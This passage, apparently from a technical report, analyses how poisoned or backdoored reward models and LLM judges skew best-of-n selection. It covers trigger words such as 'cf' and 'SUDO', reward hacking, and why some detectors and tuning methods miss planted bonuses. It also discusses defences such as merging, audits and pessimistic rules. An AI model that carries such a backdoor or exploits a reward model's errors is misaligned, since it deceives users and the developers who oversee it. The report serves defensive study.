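| Text and scores | 1.35 to 2.96 | 2.38 to 4.62 | 1.38 to 1.70 |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 to 4.90 | 1.77 to 4.00 | 1.77 to 4.71 |

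All three triggers brought the average score to at least 4 with full control, but only "cf" raised it with control over the text alone. Tong and colleagues also report that 1 percent poisoning with full control can triple the score, from 1.4 to 4.6. Their appendix gives a smaller rise, from 2.03 to 4.54, for what appears to be the same experiment.

A higher score for the attacker's model doesn't necessarily change which answer best-of-n selection returns. In this set-up, every answer from that model contains the trigger, so all of its candidates would receive the bonus. The attack could influence selection if a system pooled candidates from several models and only one of them wrote "cf".

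The study also tested direct comparisons, which are closer to best-of-n selection than single scores are. A separate judge chose between an answer from the attacker's model and one from Gemma, a Google model. With full control and "cf" as the trigger, the attacker's model won 95.0 percent of comparisons, up from 22.5 percent. The other triggers failed even with full control. The style trigger cut the win rate from 21.2 to 10.0 percent, and the sentence-structure trigger cut it to 6.25 percent. These two triggers had raised single scores to 4.00 and 4.71, so a large rise in an absolute score is weak evidence about which answer will win a comparison.

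Tong and colleagues tested ranking among many candidates only for documents. They poisoned 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train a small BERT model that ranks search results. Over 6,980 queries, the poisoned model ranked a passage containing "cf" first 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for the clean model. This shows that a trigger in the answer can move a candidate to the top of a large set. However, the attacker supplied the passage containing the trigger. In best-of-n selection, the sampler would have to generate "cf" itself, which an ordinary sampler would almost never do.

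The team also moved the trigger from the answer to the question. A judge trained with "cf" in its instructions gave an average score of 3.81 when the trigger appeared, up from 1.46, and the share of answers with the top score rose from 0 to 60 percent. An equal gain for every candidate would leave their order unchanged, but scores can't rise above 5, so once most candidates reach 5, their scores no longer distinguish them. Selection would then be close to a random pick among the tied answers. The user would lose much of the benefit of selection, but the output wouldn't be steered towards any particular trait.

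The maximum score of 5 also limits the effect of a trigger in the answer. If four of 16 candidates would earn a 5 without the trigger, a triggered answer can only tie with them, and random tie-breaking would return it one time in five. The low starting scores in *BadJudge* left plenty of room for the trigger to raise them, but a stronger sampler might leave less.

Some phrases act like answer triggers even when nobody has planted them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested this by adding a warning such as "this response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. It tried up to five pairs of phrases and counted a success if any pair reversed the reward model's preference. On two Skywork reward models with no planted backdoor, this succeeded for 33 to 36 percent of initially correct preferences on HH-RLHF and 72 to 85 percent on TruthfulQA.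 If a model sometimes praises its own answers, best-of-n selection could favor those answers because of this weakness.

### Finding and removing the backdoor

Developers can try to detect the trigger in the text or repair the reward model. Tong and colleagues tested ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less natural. It flagged 93.75 percent of answers containing "cf" but also 82.5 percent of answers without a trigger, so it is useless as a filter.

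The researchers' preferred repair is model merging. They averaged the weights of two poisoned judges, one trained to give scores and the other to compare answers. When the attacker had full control and used the "cf" trigger, merging cut the average score from 4.90 to 1.62, and no answer received the top score any more. Merging helped much less with comparisons. The attacker's model still won 58.8 percent of them, down from 95.0 percent but well above the 22.5 percent before the attack. The comparison result is more relevant to selection, which depends on the order of the answers.

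*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. The researchers trained a classifier on the differences in features between the two answers in a pair. It distinguished triggered from clean pairs with 92.7 percent accuracy on HH-RLHF and 99.3 percent on TruthfulQA. A classifier trained on the raw activations reached 54.3 and 88.7 percent on the same datasets.

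Even 92.7 percent accuracy is low for monitoring when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger and the classifier is equally accurate on prompts with and without it, only about one alarm in 80 is genuine (own arithmetic).

The team also tested three ways of correcting the scores without retraining the reward model. Before any correction, the model ranked all the clean pairs correctly and all the triggered pairs wrongly. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after each correction.

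| Correction | HH-RLHF, triggered | HH-RLHF, clean | TruthfulQA, triggered | TruthfulQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the 200 features that the trigger raises most | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Add a learned correction to the score | 21.3 | 97.7 | 91.5 | 99.5 |
| Subtract the average shift in raw activations | 0.8 | 98.1 | 2.0 | 90.0 |

Suppressing features works well on both datasets, but the choice of features matters. Suppressing 200 random ones repaired only 14.1 percent of the triggered pairs from HH-RLHF. Nobody has measured how the repair affects best-of-n selection. About 5 percent of the triggered pairs remained reversed after the repair, and best-of-n can select a harmful answer even if only one harmful candidate keeps its inflated score.

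The main weakness is that the detector and the corrections all learned from examples containing "SUDO". A developer who already knew the trigger could delete it from incoming prompts. The researchers tested whether their methods transfer to unfamiliar wording, but only for appended phrases and paraphrases, and only on a reward model without a backdoor, so it is unknown how well the methods would work against a secret trigger.

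## Reward errors that nobody planted

A reward model makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with its training data. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so an answer that the model overrates by accident moves up as far as one it overrates by the same amount because of planted comparisons. In the lunch example, the cola answer would also have won if a reward model trained without planted comparisons had given it 2.5.

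Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average error over all answers is zero, but the average error of the highest-scoring answer is 0.73 at n = 4, 1.46 at n = 32 and 2.29 at n = 1,000 (own arithmetic). That answer's true quality rises by the same amounts, because a high score is evidence of both a good answer and a positive error. The gap between score and quality widens with n even while selection is still improving the answers.

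Results on accidental reward errors apply only partly to poisoned rewards. A planted bonus favors the same content on every prompt, while accidental errors tend to favor different content on different prompts, apart from systematic biases such as one toward longer answers. The results are also nearly all about lost quality, and the content a planted bonus favors need not make an answer worse.

### The rise and fall of true reward

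Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels are too expensive for measuring true quality over thousands of candidates, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

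For best-of-n selection, they fitted the gain in gold score with

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which they calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models did better on the gold score. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve had a different shape, d(α − β log d), and both the improvement and the later decline took more KL divergence than they did with selection.

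The decline is slow as n increases, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaks at n = 100, it is still 92 percent of its maximum at n = 1,000 and 74 percent at n = 10,000, and it reaches zero only at about 5 million candidates (own arithmetic). A planted trait can spread much faster. If it has a base rate of 0.1 percent and a bonus that always wins, its share of outputs rises from 10 percent at n = 100 to 63 percent at n = 1,000. A developer who watched only average quality could easily mistake the effect of the poison for the ordinary, gradual decline.

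The fit describes the models and the range of n in that experiment, but it doesn't explain why quality falls. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso offer an explanation based on the upper tail of the error. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large differences in quality, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of answers above it then returns to the sampler's ordinary average. They also prove that a KL penalty can't rule out the problem in reinforcement learning, because a model can move a tiny amount of probability onto extremely overrated answers. This greatly raises its average reward but barely changes its KL divergence or its true usefulness.

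The result about high-scoring answers assumes that the error is independent of quality and has a heavier tail than quality does. If the error is independent but light-tailed, more optimisation keeps improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error, so their theorem describes a possible failure more than an observed one.

Independence may be the more doubtful assumption. Gui and colleagues drop it and show that even normally distributed errors can cause harm. If a reward model's errors vary most on bad answers, then as candidates are added, the highest scores eventually go to bad answers with large positive errors, and selection does worse than a random pick. In their simulations, four of the six settings with this pattern showed a clear decline within 512 candidates. In one failing setting, the reward model had a pairwise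 accuracy of 82.8 percent, which would look respectable on a benchmark.

### How much a rare error can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the loss without assuming any particular tail. They measure the reward model by its squared error on a prompt,

ε² = average of (model's score − true reward)²

taken over answers that the sampler writes. They measure the sampler by its coverage, a different quantity from the one Iyengar calls by that name. Take some better distribution of answers, π\*, as the standard to compete with, and let π be the sampler's distribution. Then

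C = average of π\*(y) / π(y)

over answers y drawn from π\*. If π\* always gives one particular good answer, and the sampler writes that answer one time in 50, C is 50. A low C means that the sampler already writes the good answers fairly often.

The loss, or regret, is the average true reward under π\* minus the average true reward of the answers that selection returns. Let R be the top of the reward scale, which starts at 0. Once n is at least a constant times C·log(R/ε), the loss is at most a constant times

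R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term is the loss from not finding a good answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from finding an overrated one, which grows with n and outweighs the first past some threshold. The best n is on the order of (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which gives a total loss on the order of (R·C·ε²·log(R/ε))^(1/3).

The second term follows from the n-fold limit. Selection multiplies each answer's probability by a factor w, which is at most n. The average error on returned answers is the average, over the sampler's answers, of w times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √((average of w²) × ε²). The average of w² over the sampler's answers equals the average of w over the returned ones, which can't exceed n.

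Huang and colleagues also show that the loss does grow with n in the worst case. For any n, there is a problem with low coverage on which best-of-n loses at least about √(n·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. No choice of n guarantees a loss below the order of ε^(2/3). They prove a smaller lower bound, ¼·√(C·ε²), for every possible method, and give another selection rule whose loss is within a constant factor of that bound.

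One of their worst cases looks like poisoning. The sampler writes a mediocre answer with probability 1/(2n), and the reward model overrates it just enough to rank it first. This answer appears among n candidates at least 39 percent of the time, and selection returns it whenever it appears. An attacker could create the same case by adding a reward bonus of the right size to an answer with a base rate of 1/(2n).

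#### The same bounds with a planted bonus

If a reward model is correct except for a planted bonus b on a fraction p of answers, its mean squared error is p·b², because the error is b on those answers and zero on the rest. When p is 1 percent and b is 0.5 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is 0.0025.

A reward model that misjudges every answer by 0.05 has the same squared error as the planted bonus. It overrates the selected answer by at most 0.05 and underrates the best answer by at most 0.05, so the selected answer is at most 0.10 worse than the best of the n, whatever n is. With the planted bonus, that gap can reach 0.5. Squared error averages over all the sampler's answers, so it doesn't distinguish a small error on every answer from a large error on a few, but selection favors the few answers that are heavily overrated.

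For the planted bonus, the second term of the bound becomes b·√(np), but a direct argument gives a tighter limit of b·np. Compared with selection by a clean model, the bonus causes a loss only when the system returns an answer with the trait. That happens at most a fraction np of the time, and the loss is then at most b. For p = 0.01 and n = 4, the general bound allows a loss of 0.2b and the direct one 0.04b. Once n reaches 1/p, the general bound is at least b, the largest loss the bonus can cause.

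The bound is also a poor guide to a safe n. Ignoring logarithms, its recommended n grows only as p^(−1/3), so it rises tenfold when the trait is a thousand times rarer. With a bonus that always wins, the number of candidates at which half the outputs carry the trait rises a thousandfold. The two differ because the bound has to cover every error of the same average size, including errors that affect far more answers than this bonus does.

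Many outputs can be poisoned even when the bound on the loss is low. If the best answer with the trait is nearly as good as the best answer without it, a small bonus can put the trait in almost every output with almost no loss in quality. This would satisfy an attacker who only wants the trait to appear, such as an advertiser.

#### Thousands of candidates in practice

To test selection at large n, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and used four unpoisoned reward models to select from sets of 8,192. Selecting with the weakest, which had 1.4 billion parameters, gave lower accuracy than no selection in 9 of 11 combinations of answer-generating model and test, though several of those differences were within the noise. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by 12 percent on school-level maths problems and by 20 percent on the harder MATH benchmark, relative to no selection.

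Selection with the other three reward models gave higher accuracy than no selection in all 33 combinations. Two of them more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH. Better reward models evidently delay the damage until n is much larger, but comparing against no selection can't show whether a smaller n would have raised accuracy further.

### Why win rate gives a different verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude that best-of-n selection is close to optimal if n is chosen well. Block worked on both papers. Their results don't contradict each other, because the second paper defines success and a good reward model differently.

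Success here is the win rate, the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the sampler, with ties counting half. The measure of the reward model is its pairwise error, e, which is how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers from the sampler. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a tie in only one of the two rankings counts as ½. Sriraman and Block prove that the loss in win rate against π\* is at most a constant times

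n·e·log(1/e) + E(n/log(1/e))

where E(M) is the part of π\*'s probability that lies above M times the sampler's own. As in the earlier bound, one term grows with n and the other shrinks. They also show that every method, however elaborate, loses at least on the order of the smallest value of M·e + E(M) in some case. Well-tuned best-of-n matches this up to a logarithmic factor. Reward hacking doesn't go away, since too large an n still makes the first term grow.

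The change of objective matters because the earlier worst cases rely on rare answers with large differences in true reward. Suppose an error in the reward model makes best-of-n return an answer worth 1 instead of one worth 100. The loss is 99 in expected reward, but at most a few comparisons in win rate. An error confined to answers the sampler rarely produces can affect only a few of the pairs that make up the pairwise error, and the win rate weights every comparison equally, however large the difference in true reward.

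Neither of the two assumptions about the reward model implies the other. Multiplying correct scores by 10 leaves the pairwise error at zero but makes the squared error large. Tiny errors in the scores of nearly equal answers can put those answers in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block accept that their assumption is too weak for the older objective, because if true rewards have no upper limit, the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is close to zero.

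Their case for win rate is strongest for chat, where people only compare answers and the size of a "true reward" is partly a convention. It is weaker where a few answers could do serious harm, because win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly dull one as one loss each. For questions with only right and wrong answers, the two objectives agree, and Huang and colleagues had already found that well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal for such questions.

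Neither objective measures what an attacker wants. A reward model could rank all answers correctly except that it always puts those with a planted trait first. If the trait appears in 1 percent of answers and is unrelated to quality, this model agrees with the true ranking on 99 percent of pairs. The table shows the results of best-of-n selection with this model (own arithmetic).

| n | Outputs with the trait | Win rate, clean model | Win rate, poisoned model |
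|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 14% | 94% | 88% |
| 32 | 28% | 97% | 85% |
| 175 | 83% | 99% | 70% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |

The win rate peaks near n = 15 and falls until about n = 175, where the system often has only one or two answers with the trait to choose from. It then recovers as that number grows. With 1,000 candidates, about ten have the trait, and the system returns the best of them. A developer who tried values of n up to 1,000 and picked the one with the highest win rate would choose 1,000. At that setting, practically every user gets the attacker's content in a well-written form.

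### Errors at the top of the ranking

Average accuracy gives every part of the ranking its ordinary weight, but selection does not. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the sampler's answers nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the quality of their top fraction δ, the average quality of the returned answers can differ by at most the full reward range times

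1 − (1 − δ)^n

This is the simple formula for the selected share, with δ in place of the base rate. A fault in the top 0.1 percent can change the result by at most 3 percent of the range at n = 32, and by at most 64 percent at n = 1,024.

Their diagnostic, tail excess, is the average true quality of the answers the reward model ranks highest minus the average over all answers. A negative value means that the top-ranked answers are worse, on average, than a random pick. Calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct.

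Gui and colleagues calculated the excess for 13 reward models on five public tests, with 32 answers per prompt. Among the top four answers, it was negative in 6 of the 65 model-test pairs, all on the same Python programming test. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three other models, correctness fell as soon as there was more than one candidate to choose from. One of these was Nemotron-340B, so a reward model's size alone does not prevent the problem.

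To check whether the diagnostic is useful, they split the prompts in half, used one half to measure tail excess and choose a cap on n, and tested the cap on the other half. With the halves also swapped, there were 130 trials, and the cap produced a clear gain in nine. When a trial where the cap helped was compared with one where it didn't, tail excess ranked the first higher 98.3 percent of the time. Tail excess therefore predicted very well whether a cap would help, but this figure doesn't measure how precisely the method finds the n at which harm begins. Ordinary pairwise accuracy did about as well, at 97.2 percent, and nine successes are too few to show which predicts better. The spread of the top scores, which can be calculated without correct answers, did worse than chance at 35.5 percent.

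So average accuracy can miss errors at the top, but in these tests it mostly didn't. Reward models that ranked badly at the top of the programming test tended to rank badly throughout. This pattern doesn't hold for poisoned reward models. Those in *Best-of-Venom* ranked ordinary pairs about as accurately as clean models did, but strongly preferred the planted answers.

Tail excess would also miss some poison. If the top answers are correct and also praise a cola, their excess is positive and the reward model passes the test. A check for poison has to compare how often the trait appears among the top answers with how often it appears overall, so the developer must have some idea of what to look for.

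Changing a reward model's input can also create a tail failure. Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 reward model 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When they included the question, correctness peaked at 64 candidates and did not reliably decline after that. When they supplied only the answers, correctness peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. Simply masking the question didn't reproduce the failure, so the change in chat format may have contributed. A developer who audits a reward model in one format and deploys it in another could miss this failure.

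### A robot with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) created the errors themselves, which let them measure overestimation directly. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts what each would do. A scoring rule weighs progress on the task against safety violations. The simulated robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats.

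The team kept the model and the robot's environment the same and put errors only into the simulator that scores the candidates. One version misplaced objects by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The team then rescored each chosen sequence with an accurate simulator.

On a task with a frying pan and misplaced objects, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their accurate score went from 0.004 to −0.001. The extra search found only movements that looked better in the faulty simulator.

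The team also counted how often the system chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With misplaced objects, the count rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75 on the same saved situations and candidates. In separate runs for each n, it rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. A filter that rejects movements predicted to be unsafe can't catch these cases, because the simulator wrongly predicted that they were safe. A filter that relies on a poisoned reward model's scores has the same weakness.

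Khattar and colleagues show some sharp reversals. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent between n = 30 and n = 75. But they picked these examples because they showed the effect strongly. The results for all 60 test cases, averaged over the three kinds of error, are milder:

| | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
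| 75 candidates, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection still helped on average, but the errors removed nearly half of the possible gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the possible reduction in violations. As with the normal errors at the start of this section, overestimation grew with n but did not make the overall result worse than no selection.

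At n = 75, the team also tried soft selection, which picks at random with better odds for higher scores. With the weak arm, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. With the strong arm, safe completion rose from 47.8 to 52.2 percent and violations fell from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. The improvement was smaller with misplaced objects, where safe completion rose from 44.5 to 45.8 percent and violations fell from 9.8 to 8.2 percent.

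These are the best of four settings for each error, and the team compared the settings on the same cases it reports, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. Two of the completion rates exceed the 49.8 percent that ordinary selection reached with an accurate simulator. With 600 episodes per setting, the difference could be due to chance. It could also arise because even the accurate simulator predicts only five steps ahead, so the movement with the best short-term score isn't always the best one for the task.

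## Changing the selection rule

A developer who doubts a reward model can still change how selection uses its scores. Khalaf and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and others have proposed rules that depend less on the single highest score, and have tested them on ordinary reward errors. None of those tests included a planted score bonus, so we can only infer how each rule would affect one.

### Drawing fewer candidates

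The simplest change is to lower n. Selection can raise a trait's share of outputs to at most n times its base rate, so going from 32 candidates to 4 lowers the limit from 32 times the base rate to 4 times. If the base rate is 1 percent and the bonus is large enough that a candidate with the trait always beats those without it, the trait's share of outputs falls from 27.5 to 3.9 percent.

Drawing 4 candidates instead of 32 removes about six sevenths of the poisoned outputs but only half of the quality gain (own arithmetic). The quality figure assumes that clean scores are normally distributed and measure quality perfectly, in which case the best of 32 answers is on average 2.07 standard deviations better than a random one, and the best of 4 is 1.03 better. The tradeoff is much worse for a common trait, since at a base rate of 20 percent the poisoned share falls only from 99.9 to 59 percent.

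A low n also protects less when best-of-n training is repeated. If fine-tuning copied the selected answers perfectly, three rounds with 4 candidates each would have the same effect as one selection from 64 candidates, which raises a trait from 1 percent of answers to 47 percent.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n is the weighted random selection that Khattar and colleagues tried on robot movements. It returns candidate i with probability

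e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λrₙ))

where r is the score and λ sets how much the scores count. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. On the poisoned lunch scores with λ = 1, the system returns the cola answer 45 percent of the time instead of always. But it would also return it 21 percent of the time on the clean scores, where ordinary selection never would.

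Suppose λ stays fixed while n grows. The sum in the denominator, divided by n, settles at the average weight of the sampler's answers. Each answer's final probability is then its original probability times its own weight, divided by that average. A bonus b multiplies an answer's weight by e^(λb). If the trait is unrelated to the clean score, the clean part of the weight averages the same with and without the trait, so it cancels, and the poisoned share tends to

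p·e^(λb) / (p·e^(λb) + 1 − p)

This is below 100 percent for any finite bonus. With a base rate of 5 percent, a bonus of two standard deviations and λ = 1, it is 28 percent. With normal scores, ordinary selection exceeds 28 percent before n = 16 and approaches 100 percent as n grows. The derivation requires the average weight to be finite, which is true for normal scores but not for scores with a power-law tail.

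The ceiling reduces the gain in quality, and using a smaller n instead can work better. If scores are normally distributed, λ = 1 raises the average clean score by one standard deviation. Ordinary best-of-5 under the same poisoned reward model raises it slightly more, by 1.03 standard deviations, and only 18 percent of its outputs carry the trait (own arithmetic).

#### Tuning λ with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues choose λ with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a set of answers that have both a reward model score and a trusted score, perhaps from a stronger but expensive judge. The algorithm converts the reward model's scores to percentiles and searches for the λ at which percentile and trusted score are uncorrelated among the selected answers. Favoring high scorers more strongly improves quality up to that setting and reduces it beyond that.

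In one test, the team took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true reward in the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary selection. In another test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels. When ordinary selection improved and then declined, tuned soft selection stayed at the peak. The best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection, in cases where the small model was wrong throughout.

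HedgeTune would catch a planted trait only if the trusted scores mark it down. Suppose they don't, and the trusted score equals the clean score. With normal scores in units of one standard deviation, the average clean score of answers at a given poisoned score rises with slope

1 − b²·q(1 − q)

where q is the share of answers at that score that have the trait. Since q(1 − q) is never more than a quarter, the slope is never negative for a bonus of up to two standard deviations (own derivation). More aggressive selection then always looks like an improvement, and a developer who tunes for quality will keep increasing it. At n = 1,024, 96 percent of outputs in this example have the trait.

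A larger bonus causes a different problem. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one peak or trough as the setting changes. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. It holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the reward score rises, but a planted trait can add another change. For example, with the earlier reward model that always ranked responses with the trait first, the win rate rose, fell and then recovered as n grew. A search for a flat point on that curve could stop at either the peak or the trough.

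### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues limit how far selection can raise any answer's probability, however many candidates it draws. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw and score n candidates, and find a threshold t such that the candidates' average excess over t equals a chosen number β. A candidate below t has an excess of zero.
2. Go through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its excess. A candidate with the highest possible score is always accepted.
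3. Return the first accepted candidate. If the algorithm rejects them all, return one more draw from the sampler without selection.

Suppose the sampler produces the four lunch answers equally often, and β is 0.5. On the poisoned scores, the threshold is 1.43, and the excesses are 1.07 for the cola, 0.67 for the iced tea, 0.27 for the sparkling water and zero for "whatever the guests like". The rule returns the cola 53 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent on the clean scores.

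With enough candidates, the rule multiplies an answer's probability by the amount its score exceeds t, divided by β. This factor can't be larger than (R − t)/β, where R is the top of the reward scale. Drawing more candidates makes the result more accurate but doesn't make the selection favor high scores more strongly, so the guaranteed limit on lost quality no longer grows with n.

The table shows the change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to no selection, using 8,192 candidates.

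| Test and reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, weakest reward model | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| MATH, weakest reward model | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| School maths, largest reward model | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MATH, largest reward model | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The pessimistic rule turned a loss into a gain with the weakest reward model but reduced the gain with the largest. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic rule, because the team reported the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. They say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs similarly on these tasks.

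Against a planted bonus, the cap works like the n-fold limit. The next table compares the rules, with each applied to percentiles of the reward score and set so that the returned answer averages the 80th percentile. It shows the poisoned share for a trait with a base rate of 1 percent and a bonus that always wins. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume unlimited candidates for every rule except best-of-4.

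| Rule | Poisoned share |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 4.8 | 4.7% |
| Ordinary best-of-4 | 3.9% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.18 | 3.3% |
| Random pick from the top 40 percent | 2.5% |

The differences between the rules are small. They all keep the share low here because none of them selects strongly for high scores, and a developer who wanted the 97th percentile would have to accept a much higher share with any of them. Choosing β by measured accuracy also has the same weakness as HedgeTune, because a trait that leaves the answer correct doesn't affect accuracy.

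### Caution: lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat every high score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify which high scores deserve less trust. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of answers that the sampler wrote to training prompts. The predictor's error should be small on similar answers and large on unusual ones. At selection time, the system subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared error from each candidate's reward score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

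The team trained the predictor on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested selection with up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks not in the predictor's training data.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
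| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most, but not all, of the decline at large n, despite the paper's claim that accuracy keeps rising. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that even correct answers sometimes lack the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

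An obvious objection is that answers with the trait may look familiar, because the planted answers were in the poisoned reward model's training data. The predictor learns from the sampler's answers, though, not from the reward model's comparisons, which partly answers the objection. With the 5,000 training examples used here, a trait with a base rate of 0.1 percent would appear about five times, so the predictor might never learn to reproduce it.

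The reply weakens as the trait becomes more common. At a base rate of 5 percent, the predictor would see about 250 examples. In *Best-of-Venom*, the sampler had been fine-tuned on planted answers, so such answers would be ordinary output for it. A rare trait can also look familiar, for example when it is one friendly sentence about a cola in an otherwise normal recipe. The paper's theory assumes that the reward model is right about the features that vary among typical answers and wrong only about other features. A planted bonus on fluent, typical text breaks that assumption.

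Caution could still reduce the effect of the poison without detecting it, because it gives the reward less weight. The best settings on GSM8K put 0.6 to 0.8 of the weight on the penalty. If the reward has a weight of 0.2 and is unrelated to the penalty, a bonus of two standard deviations shrinks to about half a standard deviation of the combined score. With a base rate of 5 percent and normal scores, the poisoned share at n = 32 would drop from 53 to roughly 12 percent (own arithmetic). Selecting on the penalty alone would ignore the bonus, and the poisoned trait would appear at its base rate if responses with it were as familiar as those without it. In both cases the developer also loses most or all of the reward model's information about quality.

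### A second scorer

Another reward model can expose the bonus if it was trained on comparisons the attacker didn't touch. Suppose the clean lunch scores come from such a model and the system averages them with the poisoned scores. The cola gets 1.95 and the iced tea 2.1, so the system selects the iced tea again. Averaging halves the bonus. In the running example with a base rate of 5 percent and normally distributed scores, reducing the bonus from two standard deviations to one cuts the poisoned share at n = 32 from 53 to about 24 percent, provided the models otherwise agree.

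Taking the lower of the two scores is stricter, because an answer then needs a high score from the clean model as well. The bonus still helps poisoned answers somewhat, because either model can underrate an ordinary answer, but in effect only the clean model can underrate a poisoned one. If the two models' errors are independent and normal with the same spread, even an unlimited bonus raises the lower score by only 0.56 of an error's standard deviation on average (own arithmetic). The rule requires the two models' scores to be on a common scale.

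Several reward models trained on the same poisoned comparisons offer much less protection. Averaging their scores reduces random errors, which differ between models, but not the bonus, which every model learns from the same labels. The bonus therefore becomes larger relative to the spread of scores. If quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 2 equals 1.4 standard deviations of a single model's scores and 1.8 standard deviations of the four-model average. Randomly splitting one poisoned dataset between two models doesn't help either, because each half contains the same proportion of planted comparisons.

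Separate data can't help when the sampler produces no good answer without the trait, as often happened with the most saturated samplers in *Best-of-Venom* and the engineered ones in *Alignment Tampering*.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

A developer can also keep the rule and check what it favors. To do this, the developer draws n candidates for each of many prompts, scores them, and compares how often a trait occurs among all candidates with how often it occurs among the winners. If the score is unrelated to the trait, every candidate for a prompt is equally likely to win, and the two rates should match, even if the trait is more common for some prompts than for others.

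If each of 500 prompts has 16 candidates and 5 percent of all candidates have a trait, about 25 of the 500 winners should have it when the trait is not linked to the score. Chance would rarely produce more than 40, while a bonus of two standard deviations would produce about 190 if scores are normally distributed. A bonus for a rare trait can also be detected. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, only about 8 of the 8,000 candidates would have the trait. Nearly all of those 8 would win if the bonus were always large enough to decide the selection, whereas chance would produce a winner with the trait in at most half of such prompt sets (own arithmetic).

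The audit detects any link between a trait and high scores, whatever created it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies reward models' biases towards length, extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, and the audit could flag all of them with no attacker involved. It would also flag a trait that is more common in better answers. Repeating the audit with a reward model trained on separate data helps, since a trait that becomes more common only under the suspect model deserves a closer look. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the trait also helps, because it separates a direct bonus for the trait from a link with quality. Neither check shows intent, because honest annotators may have liked the trait.

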